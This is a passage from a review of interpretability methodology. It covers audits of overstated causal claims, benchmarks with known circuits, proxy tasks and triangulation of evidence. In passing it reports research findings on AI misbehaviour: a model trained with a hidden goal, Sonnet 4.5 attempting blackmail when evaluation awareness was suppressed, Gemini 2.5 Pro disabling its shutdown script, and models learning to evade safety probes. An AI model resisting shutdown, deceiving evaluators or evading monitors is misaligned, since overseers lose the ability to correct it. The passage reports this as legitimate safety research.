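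For models that already exist, the filability rule is practical because a regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. But the company making the claim chooses which settings to list, so it could increase the share that support the most common claim by including many similar settings or leaving out ones that lead to different claims. Even with an honest list, most settings can support a false claim if most of the methods share the same error.

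## Audits of what published papers claim

Two groups published audits in 2026 that tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of individual claims with the methods behind them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would connect a paper's measurements to its causal conclusions.

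### Wording compared with method

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 conference papers, workshop papers and preprints dating from 2021 to 2026. They gave each claim two rungs on Pearl's causal ladder, one for the strongest conclusion that the method can support and one for what the wording implies. The gap is

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung).

Linear probing only observes activations, so it belongs on rung 1. The codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, along with "represents", "computes" and "the circuit". If researchers train an accurate probe and conclude that the model "encodes" the property, the gap between claim and evidence is 2. The gap would be 0 if they wrote that the property "is decodable from" the activations.

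Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their methods supported (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. A typical one-rung gap was an activation patching result described with a phrase like "performs the task" or "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts does not explain the gap. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the field's unsettled vocabulary and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

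The same habits of speech may inflate the figure. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from", and Joshi and colleagues' own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under that reading, the probing example has no gap. Similarly, "the circuit" may mean only the circuit that the researchers found. Joshi and colleagues also ignored hedges, counting "may encode" the same as "encodes", because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader might take away. When they recoded the 12 claims whose gap came entirely from conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47.0%.

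These choices matter because the main annotation did not put any paper's method on rung 3, so every claim with a rung 3 verb counted as a gap, however thorough the experiments. In one paper that the auditors used for calibration, researchers had reverse-engineered an algorithm in a tightly constrained mathematical setting. Several groups had replicated the findings, but the paper's wording still produced gaps.

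The audit can also make the opposite error and miss an overclaim, because the method rung depends on the type of experiment and not on its quality. If Makelov and colleagues had written that their misleading direction in GPT-2 small "mediates" the model's answer, the audit would have found no gap, because patching and "mediates" are both on rung 2.

### Language models as annotators

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned the rungs behind the 53.5% figure, with human oversight. As a check, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, classify the same claims using the same codebook and paper texts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.66 for the method rung, but 0.56 for the claim rung, which concerns wording and fell below the minimum of 0.6 they had set in advance.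 All seven models chose the same claim rung for only 34.4% of claims.

The models' gap rates ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects variation between papers but not between annotators. Even Opus 4.5's rate was only 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the search tools and repeated revision of the original session. Joshi and colleagues call 47–54% the robust range, but that range accounts only for recoding the 12 conventional phrases.

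Human reviewers checked 43 claims from 12 papers, and 84% needed no correction. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. In two cases, Opus 4.5 had missed an intervention and placed the method too low, which can make a gap look larger than it is. The check was mainly factual, so it gives little evidence of whether human experts would put "encodes" on rung 3. People also judged about 25 calibration claims, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how often the models agreed with these human judgments. They acknowledge that the models might agree with one another because they were trained on the same literature and share its biases.

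Human annotators might not have agreed any better. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) followed a registered protocol to review 1,170 medical studies that were not randomised trials. Two reviewers independently rated how strongly the main sentence of each abstract implied causation, on a four-point scale. Despite training and continuing discussion, their agreement was only 0.29 on Krippendorff's α. When 47 reviewers rated single words, 26 thought that even "associate" implied some causation. The 0.29 is not directly comparable with the models' 0.56, because the scale and task were different, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the language itself.

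### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu are less interested in verbs than in missing steps of reasoning. They distinguish *validation*, which establishes what changed when researchers intervened, from *identification*, which explains why that change points to one mechanism and not another. A high faithfulness score validates a circuit. To conclude that the circuit is *the* mechanism, researchers also need assumptions that the score does not test. Lin and Liu list examples for four methods:

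| Method | What researchers usually report | What they also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of the patch on the output | The effect did not pass through a dormant or parallel pathway, and the circuit includes every relevant pathway |
| SAE steering | Change in behaviour | The SAE's features are the model's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | How closely interventions on the network match the proposed algorithm | The match is real and not a product of the search |
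| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept is in the ablated part, and the ablation removes all of it |

Work by Leask and colleagues has been cited as evidence that the SAE assumption can fail. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. An SAE's features therefore depend partly on the size researchers choose.

For the audit, one coder read ten papers and rated each on four dimensions. Two human coders then applied the same scheme to thirty papers.

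| Dimension | Result for the ten papers | Agreement on the thirty papers |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal, neither with a stated basis for identification; 8 implicitly causal | 80% (κ = 0.56) |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section; 6 with partial discussion; 4 with none | 57% (κ = 0.26) |
| Falsifiability | 0 with a test of an assumption; 3 with a sensitivity analysis only; 7 with neither | 77% (κ = 0.52) |
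| Validation metric used in place of identification | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no | 77% (κ = 0.43) |

None of the thirty papers Lin and Liu audited had a dedicated section on assumptions. Either 19 or 26 used a validation metric in place of identification, depending on which rule Lin and Liu used to resolve disagreements between coders. Under the stricter rule, the count included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching, where researchers have written more about possible illusions. The two papers that kept validation and identification apart, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, both set out to show how a method can fail.

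### The five-part disclosure rule

Lin and Liu propose that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it.
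5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

In an example using the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the abstract would state a causal claim based on activation patching. The main text would list the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

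The results from Wang and colleagues already cast doubt on all three assumptions. They searched for gaps in the circuit and found large ones, backup heads can take over after an ablation, and the logit difference compares only the two names. Under the disclosure rule, they would probably have claimed that these heads contribute to the choice between the two names, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

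Lin and Liu's rule has a loophole: it exempts papers that avoid causal vocabulary. Some medical journals already forbid causal language outside randomised trials, and Haber and colleagues show that papers can still imply causation under such norms. "Cause" was the main linking word in only 0.8% of the abstracts they reviewed, while "associate" was in 45.7%. Yet among the 400 abstracts that recommended some action, 44.5% of the recommendations implied causation more strongly than the sentence reporting the result.

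Interpretability researchers could similarly write that a feature is "associated with" deception and then recommend suppressing it to make a model honest. That advice makes sense only if the feature affects deception. A rule that also covered recommendations would be harder to evade by changing a verb. Haber and colleagues suggest that researchers state the quantity they are trying to estimate instead of restricting word choice. Joshi and colleagues begin their checklist with a similar question, and also ask authors to list the alternatives they have not ruled out and the models and tasks the claim applies to.

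### The audits by their own standard

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and say the results do not estimate how common the problem is. The coder searched the main texts, which supports the finding that these papers lack assumption sections. Some of the other ratings are doubtful. The IOI paper got a "no" for falsifiability, although its completeness test addresses one of the assumptions listed for it. Lin and Liu also describe the study as patching 10 heads, but the circuit has 26.

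The extension to thirty papers has a more basic flaw, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so the coders would have counted zero such sections even if every paper had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, and defend the design as a check on what readers see first. They still treat the zero as their most robust finding, although it provides no evidence about the main texts.

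Agreement on disclosure was also low (κ = 0.26). In a later recoding of the thirty papers, a second coder's ratings agreed with the earlier ones barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable way. It could equally mean that the coding rules are vague or that abstracts contain too little information. Agreement that the assumptions were missing would also have supported their case, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it, and their own rule asks authors to specify such a result.

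### What a better audit would do

Neither audit gives a reliable estimate of how often interpretability researchers overstate their evidence. But the audits do show that a claim's wording often does not reveal how strong the claim is, which is a reason to want a standard. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on rung 3 in their codebook and rung 1 in their checklist, and the seven models' ratings differed on most claims even when the models were given the codebook. If authors had to state which kind of claim they were making, readers would not have to infer it from a verb.

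To measure overstatement, auditors would need a random sample from a defined set of papers, coding rules registered in advance, full texts, and separate ratings of the wording and the quality of the evidence. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, rated wording and evidence separately for the 50 health studies most shared on social media. Two reviewers and an arbitrator assessed how well each study supported a causal conclusion, considering problems such as uncontrolled variables and limited generalisability. They judged the language too strong in 34% of studies. When they instead compared their separate ratings of language and evidence, the figure was 42%.

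For interpretability, reviewers could check whether researchers tested their explanation on held-out data, ran null baselines and reported negative cases, all of which Lan and colleagues include in their proposed guidelines. The main obstacle is the time this takes. Haber, Smith and colleagues estimated that each reviewer spent three to six hours per study, so three reviewers would need a total of 450 to 900 hours for 50 papers. Joshi and colleagues collected 1,468 classifications from models for about $139. As a reasonable compromise, human experts could code a random subset without seeing the models' answers, and the auditors could publish the agreement between experts and models before using models for the rest. They could also ask some of the papers' authors what they meant.

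Medical researchers have also studied where overstatement enters. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) had access to the submitted manuscripts and reviewers' reports for papers in *The BMJ*, as well as the published versions. With similar access, auditors of interpretability papers could find out whether peer review makes claims stronger or weaker. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, researchers rated the causal wording of 300 statements in diabetes guidelines and how much each associated recommendation depended on causal evidence. The same approach would work for safety assessments in which AI developers cite interpretability findings.

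## Validating a method on known mechanisms or practical tasks

The main alternative to requiring several kinds of evidence for every claim is to show that one method gives correct answers and then rely on it. A doctor doesn't check each thermometer reading against other instruments, because the manufacturer has already tested the thermometer at known temperatures. Interpretability researchers can similarly test a method on a network whose mechanism they know, or on a practical task where they can measure success. These tests are also the main source of the error rates needed to compare one good method with several weak ones.

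### Programs compiled into weights

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that later supplied the hard-coded circuits for the hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues. It takes programs in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of instruction. Tracr turns elementwise instructions, which change the value at each position separately, into MLP layers. It turns select-aggregate instructions, which choose some positions and average the values there, into attention heads.

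For example, one program computes the proportion of x's up to each position in its input. On the input "xacx", an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the encoded input, one holds the marks and one holds the proportions. A researcher therefore knows which components matter and what each one writes to which dimensions.

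Networks compiled from known programs allow unusually strict tests. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct the RASP program from a compiled network's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it generated computed the same function as the original. This test isn't possible on GPT-2 small because there is no original program to compare against.

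However, compiled weights are much simpler than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The network that counts x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

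A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its internal states no longer matched those of the compiled original, with the cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs staying around 0.8. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each position to which a token could move, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number. Even after this very limited training, the known mechanism was a partly wrong description of the network. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not full validation.

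### Networks trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to use a circuit chosen in advance. They built on an existing technique that assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, researchers copy a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, make the corresponding swap in the program, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

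That technique places no constraint on components without an assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network has three components, only one of which has a step assigned to it. The network could match the program on every swap while the other two components also influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a "strictness" penalty, which applies whenever swapping an unassigned component's activation changes the output:

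total loss = task loss + swap loss + w × strictness loss,

where w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained the main networks until they passed every test of both kinds on separate validation data.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Gupta and colleagues scored five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks by AUROC, which here measures how reliably a method ranks connections in the true circuit above those outside it. Two of the methods were ACDC, which tests connections by ablating them, and subnetwork probing, which learns what components it can remove. ACDC clearly performed better (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits found by hand could not establish which was better.

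ACDC also beat edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. ACDC did not significantly beat EAP-IG, a slower version of EAP that computes the gradients at several intermediate points.

EAP and subnetwork probing may have scored poorly mainly because of the networks they were tested on. Both methods rely on gradients, and these networks' gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to pass every swap test. A normally trained model might not have this problem.

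InterpBench tested how realistic its networks were by comparing them with compiled networks and with normally trained networks for the same tasks. ACDC was run on all three kinds at various thresholds, and whatever it rejected was ablated. After ablation, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks tracked that of the normally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of the compiled networks did. But all the networks compared were tiny, and each did only one task.

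The ground truth is also somewhat uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, components outside the supposed circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable. Researchers still use both kinds of network, for instance in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

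### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a network with a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and on four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers upload circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set.

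Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so the benchmark uses faithfulness instead:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1 across those sizes, so 0 is best. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average of f itself, and higher is better. CMD suits researchers who want to explain everything that the model does on a task, including its mistakes, while CPR suits those looking for components that help it succeed.

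These are some of the results:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with activations from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
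| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG with varied inputs performed best overall, with several others close behind.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a model. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might store a 1 to carry. If a researcher replaces that 1 with the value stored when the model adds 30 and 47, which has nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

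Distributed alignment search, which optimises for directions with the desired effect, generally did best. SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions. For example, on easy science questions in Gemma-2, swapping the variable that represents the right answer's position succeeded 76% of the time with distributed alignment search, 63% with selected ordinary dimensions and 54% with selected SAE features.

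This result alone does not justify relying on distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues used the same method to find their misleading direction in GPT-2 small, and that direction changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. A direction like that could score well on the benchmark, which checks only whether a swap gives the predicted output.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported new entries. One team averaged the scores from four circuit-finding methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on IOI, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with varied inputs. A CPR above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the higher score does not necessarily mean a better explanation of the model. CMD on the same task barely changed, since several methods had already reached 0.02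 or 0.03.

Gains were larger in locating variables. Two non-linear extensions of distributed alignment search raised the score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. The simpler extension did not improve on the original method for the carried digit, scoring 53% against 54%.

Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may be flexible enough to find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. They call for more controls to rule this out. The circuit-finding part of the benchmark had a known circuit to test against, but none of the new entries had a score for it.

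### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a model to behave in a certain way, rather than build in a circuit, and ask other people to work out what they did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites a study in which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to have a hidden goal. Investigators who had not been told the goal then tried to discover it. The team lists extracting a hidden goal among the things SAEs have proved useful for.

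This kind of test works on much larger models than InterpBench does. *Research*, a list of projects by one of InterpBench's authors, includes a December 2025 open-source replication of the hidden-goal model. It uses Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

But the ground truth is less detailed, because the people who trained the model know which goal they intended to give it but not which components carry it out. Correctly naming the goal therefore validates a way of discovering what a model has learned, but provides little evidence that a proposed circuit is right. Investigators might also work out the goal by questioning the model, so a fair test of an internal method needs a comparison group without access to the internals. With a single planted goal, each team can succeed or fail only once, which is far too little data to estimate how often a method is wrong.

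### Should passing such tests be a requirement?

In a 2025 LessWrong post in *Zach Furman's Shortform*, Furman argued that interpretability researchers have adopted the habits of mainstream machine learning without its safeguards. Researchers who work on making models more capable can get by with weak statistics because public benchmarks expose bad ideas, but no comparable benchmark measures whether someone has understood a network.

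Furman used the example of a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. The analyses produced plausible accounts that failed to explain how the chip works. Furman concluded that researchers must design their own safeguards and, before publishing, should ask how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

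An InterpBench co-author asked in reply why the field should not simply *require* methods to succeed on models with a known mechanism. This requirement would replace many separate sources of doubt with a single engineering problem, making the test models realistic enough. The co-author said this had been the idea behind InterpBench and could still work with better execution. The microprocessor study had also recommended validating methods on systems that people already understand.

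Furman agreed that this was a good research direction but did not think it could replace ordinary scientific care. Researchers who train a model realistically can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm may be unrealistic. Furman did not consider this problem unsolvable, but thought it ruled out trying to raise InterpBench scores the way developers try to raise capability benchmark scores.

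Both problems had already appeared in practice. The compressed Tracr network learned a different encoding from the one its designers had written, and the InterpBench networks had unusually small gradients. The two positions are compatible to some extent, because a journal could require a method to pass tests on known mechanisms and still expect controls when someone applied it to a new model. The disagreement is mostly about how much passing those tests should count.

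### Transfer to ordinary and frontier models

A method's accuracy on a built network carries over to a frontier model only if the two are alike in whatever the method depends on. A gradient-based method needs gradients that behave similarly in both. A method that ablates one connection at a time needs a similar amount of redundancy, since backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. The frontier model must also contain the kind of mechanism the method looks for. An InterpBench network has one small circuit for one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks and may rely mostly on large collections of heuristics, as Redwood Research suspected.

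The scores from Mueller and colleagues allow a rough check of how well results on a known circuit transfer to ordinary models. They tested ten methods on the known circuit and on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. The methods' scores on the known circuit have a rank correlation of about 0.65 with their scores on Qwen and about zero with their scores on GPT-2 small. The correlation between the two ordinary models is only about 0.47, so scores on the known circuit predict the ranking on Qwen at least as well as scores on GPT-2 small do. These figures are very uncertain because there are only ten methods, and several are variants of one another.

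Much of the disagreement comes from one method, patching every connection, which ranked last on the known circuit, below random scores, but first on GPT-2 small. Without it, the correlation between the results on those two rises to about 0.35. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have scored worse because it is very slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They also suggest that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. Too few examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not down to the method's 0.28, though random scores averaged 0.44, which suggests that the measure itself is noisy.

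This result makes the idea of a minimum bar harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in their simple networks won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art models. By that rule, researchers should stop patching individual connections, even though doing so gave the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 small. But a faithful circuit can still be the wrong one, and without knowing GPT-2 small's true circuit, nobody can tell whether the method's score on that model or its score on the simple networks is misleading.

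Some of the mismatch comes from how the benchmark scores ordinary models. On the known circuit, EAP did slightly better with average activations than with activations from other inputs (0.78 against 0.73), but on GPT-2 small it did far worse with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected the GPT-2 small result because the benchmark also uses activations from other inputs to measure faithfulness, which favors methods that use them too.

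Frontier models also go through kinds of training that these networks do not. One project listed in *Research* found that models can learn to evade some probes for harmful content when researchers reward them for it. A probe that passed every test before such training could therefore fail after it. Current evidence on transfer is also limited in scale, since the largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters.

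### Measuring success on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely avoids the problem of ground truth by judging research by its results on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and developing something more complicated only if those fail.

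The team's main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them.

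The team also changed its approach partly because of its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but found it hard to tell what a smaller error meant in practice. It learned more from proxy tasks. The researchers had predicted that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

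The simplest method is sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, researchers read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. The model always complied after they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, so they did not need to examine its activations.

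The team is sceptical of purpose-built networks for much the same reasons as Furman. It warns that work on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It holds such projects to a higher standard, but still considers finding a hidden goal a good proxy task. It regards all methods as flawed, so it doesn't propose relying on a single trusted one. It thinks rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and carefully combining evidence from several sources.

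Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside that task. Researchers therefore need to rule out other internal explanations that would produce the same success but fail on the real goal. They interpret the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as another case of the identifiability problem, arguing that the training data allowed too many representations and did not determine which features should generalise.

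Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. It gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying, which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It recommends continuing to look for ways a method could do well on the proxy without achieving the goal, testing on different data and changing the proxy if necessary. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the necessary assumptions in advance, so that they know what to check before deployment. But their SAE example explains a failure that others had already found by experiment, so it is weak evidence that stating the assumptions would have allowed researchers to predict the failure.

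The Sonnet 4.5 test shows why the assumptions matter. According to Google DeepMind, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Either those directions removed only the mention, not the awareness, or the direction that did increase misbehaviour also changed something else. The team points out that choosing a direction because it produces more misbehaviour would bias the result. Researchers could instead choose it using separate evidence of evaluation awareness, then apply it in situations the model already takes to be real. If misbehaviour rose there as well, the direction would probably be doing more than removing awareness of the test.

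## When agreement between imperfect methods counts as evidence

Whether several flawed methods can substitute for one validated method depends largely on how often each method supports a false claim and whether the methods tend to support the same false claims. Epidemiologists have had to think about this because they often can't run an experiment that would settle a question. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, give the example of alcohol and dementia, where a decisive trial would have to assign young people to drink or abstain for most of their lives.

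### Triangulation and replication

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from several approaches to a causal question, where each approach's main sources of bias are largely unrelated to those of the others. If three approaches would each go wrong for a different reason, they are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, use the same definition and credit it to Munafò and Davey Smith.

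Replication repeats a study with much the same method on new data. It can show that a result was not a fluke, but it also repeats any bias in the method. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* places replication at one end of a continuum and triangulation at the other, with tests under new conditions in between. In interpretability, rerunning activation patching on new prompts would be replication, while predicting the same result from the model's weights would be closer to triangulation.

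Lawlor and colleagues don't count agreement between several statistical methods as evidence when the methods are applied to one dataset. For example, if income affects the result but researchers never measured it, every method that adjusts only for measured differences will give a similar wrong answer.

Even quite different study designs can share a bias. Suppose a trial estimates how much LDL cholesterol contributes to heart disease by assigning some people to take statins. If statins also affect the heart in some other way, the estimate will wrongly include that effect. A genetic study that uses variants of the gene whose product statins block will probably have the same bias. Lawlor and colleagues would instead use variants that affect cholesterol by another route.

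Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their biases point in opposite directions. Ablation can understate a component's importance when backup components take over. Steering can overstate it by producing effects that the component never has in normal use. If the two methods give the same result, bias is a less likely explanation than it would be if both tended to overstate importance.

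The methods must also address the same question. Three kinds of study found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The genetic studies found the largest effect, although they seemed the least likely to exaggerate it, probably because genetic differences act over a lifetime. That was about 55 years here, while the observational studies covered about 13 years and the trials about 5. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the related argument that, for AI explanations, "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, so two tests of it can disagree even though both measure how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

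### A worked example

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims about model internals, of which 20% are true. Each method supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false claim 30% of the time. One method will therefore support 160 of the 200 true claims and 240 of the 800 false ones. A claim that this method supports has a 160 / (160 + 240) = 40% chance of being true.

If the methods' errors are independent, each further method keeps 80% of the remaining true claims and 30% of the remaining false ones:

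| Result | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Two independent positives | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Three independent positives | 102.4 | 21.6 | 83% |
| One positive from a validated method | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The validated method also supports 80% of true claims, but only 5% of false ones. Agreement among three independent weak methods is slightly stronger evidence than support from the validated method. But only about half of true claims get support from all three, so a rule requiring unanimity would reject many correct findings.

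Now suppose that 20% of the false claims involve an artefact that triggers every method. For instance, two properties might always occur together in the prompts, so that every method mistakes one for the other. To keep each method's overall false-positive rate at 30%, its rate q on the other false claims must satisfy

0.2 + 0.8q = 0.3,

which gives q = 0.125. The chance that all three methods support a false claim is then

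0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.2016,

or about 161 of the 800 false claims. The chance that a claim with three positives is true is 102.4 / (102.4 + 161.3) ≈ 39%, no better than with one positive. Anyone who tested the methods separately would miss the problem, because each still has a false-positive rate of 30%.

Two positives would give 43% in this case, so the third positive lowers the probability. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in archaeological and legal evidence, where unanimous support can reduce confidence once a systemic failure is possible. True claims fail some tests by chance, but claims with the artefact never do, so a negative third result would rule out the artefact and raise the probability to 75%. With independent methods, two positives and one negative would give only 34%.

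Much smaller artefacts also lower the probability that a claim is true after three positive results. An artefact that affects 1% of false claims lowers it from 83% to 79%, just below the figure for the validated method. One that affects 5% lowers it to 66%, and one that affects 10% lowers it to 54%.

However, the strength of evidence from the validated method also depends on its error rate. If researchers measured the 5% rate on networks with known mechanisms, but the rate in an ordinary language model is really 15%, a positive result makes the claim 57% likely to be true instead of 80%. So the calculation doesn't favour either side in general. Advocates of a single method need evidence that its accuracy carries over to the model being studied, just as advocates of agreement need evidence that the methods fail independently.

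### The case for agreement

One practical argument for combining tools is that much progress in engineering has come from using many techniques together, whereas interpretability papers usually study one at a time. Image classifiers improved quickly because researchers combined better architectures with better training methods, and the reinforcement learning system Rainbow set a record using only existing techniques. In both cases, researchers could tell from a benchmark score that the combination worked. Researchers who combine three interpretability tools usually have no such score, so these examples are better evidence that combining tools can be powerful than that a claim is true when the tools agree.

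Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make a more direct case. They argue that an explanation of a model is trustworthy only if different methods with the same goal produce it. If X(f) and X̂(f) are two methods' explanations of a model f, they require

d(X(f), φ(X̂(f))) < ε,

where φ translates one kind of explanation into the other, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The methods should also give *different* explanations for models that differ substantially.

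Before comparing methods, Schuster and Boge would check that each one gives similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones. Many saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier, fail this check because they look much the same for trained and untrained networks. Agreement between two such maps would therefore be little evidence of what influenced the classifier.

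These checks could expose some shared artefacts, because a method that responds to an artefact will often give the same answer for a model without the claimed mechanism. But Schuster and Boge leave the tolerances to be set case by case, and acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They have evidence that popular methods fail their criteria, but no evidence yet that explanations which pass are usually correct.

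*XALIGN* (2026) compares three methods for explaining credit-risk predictions. It treats agreement between them as evidence, but not proof, that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, and it uses disagreements to identify predictions that need a closer look. However, two of the methods, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, estimate the same quantity, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with the third method.

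### The case against agreement

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether agreement between explanation methods is a good way to evaluate them. They used five methods that score how much each word in a text contributed to a model's prediction, and also derived scores from the models' attention weights. They ran these on 500 examples from each of five datasets, with two kinds of model.

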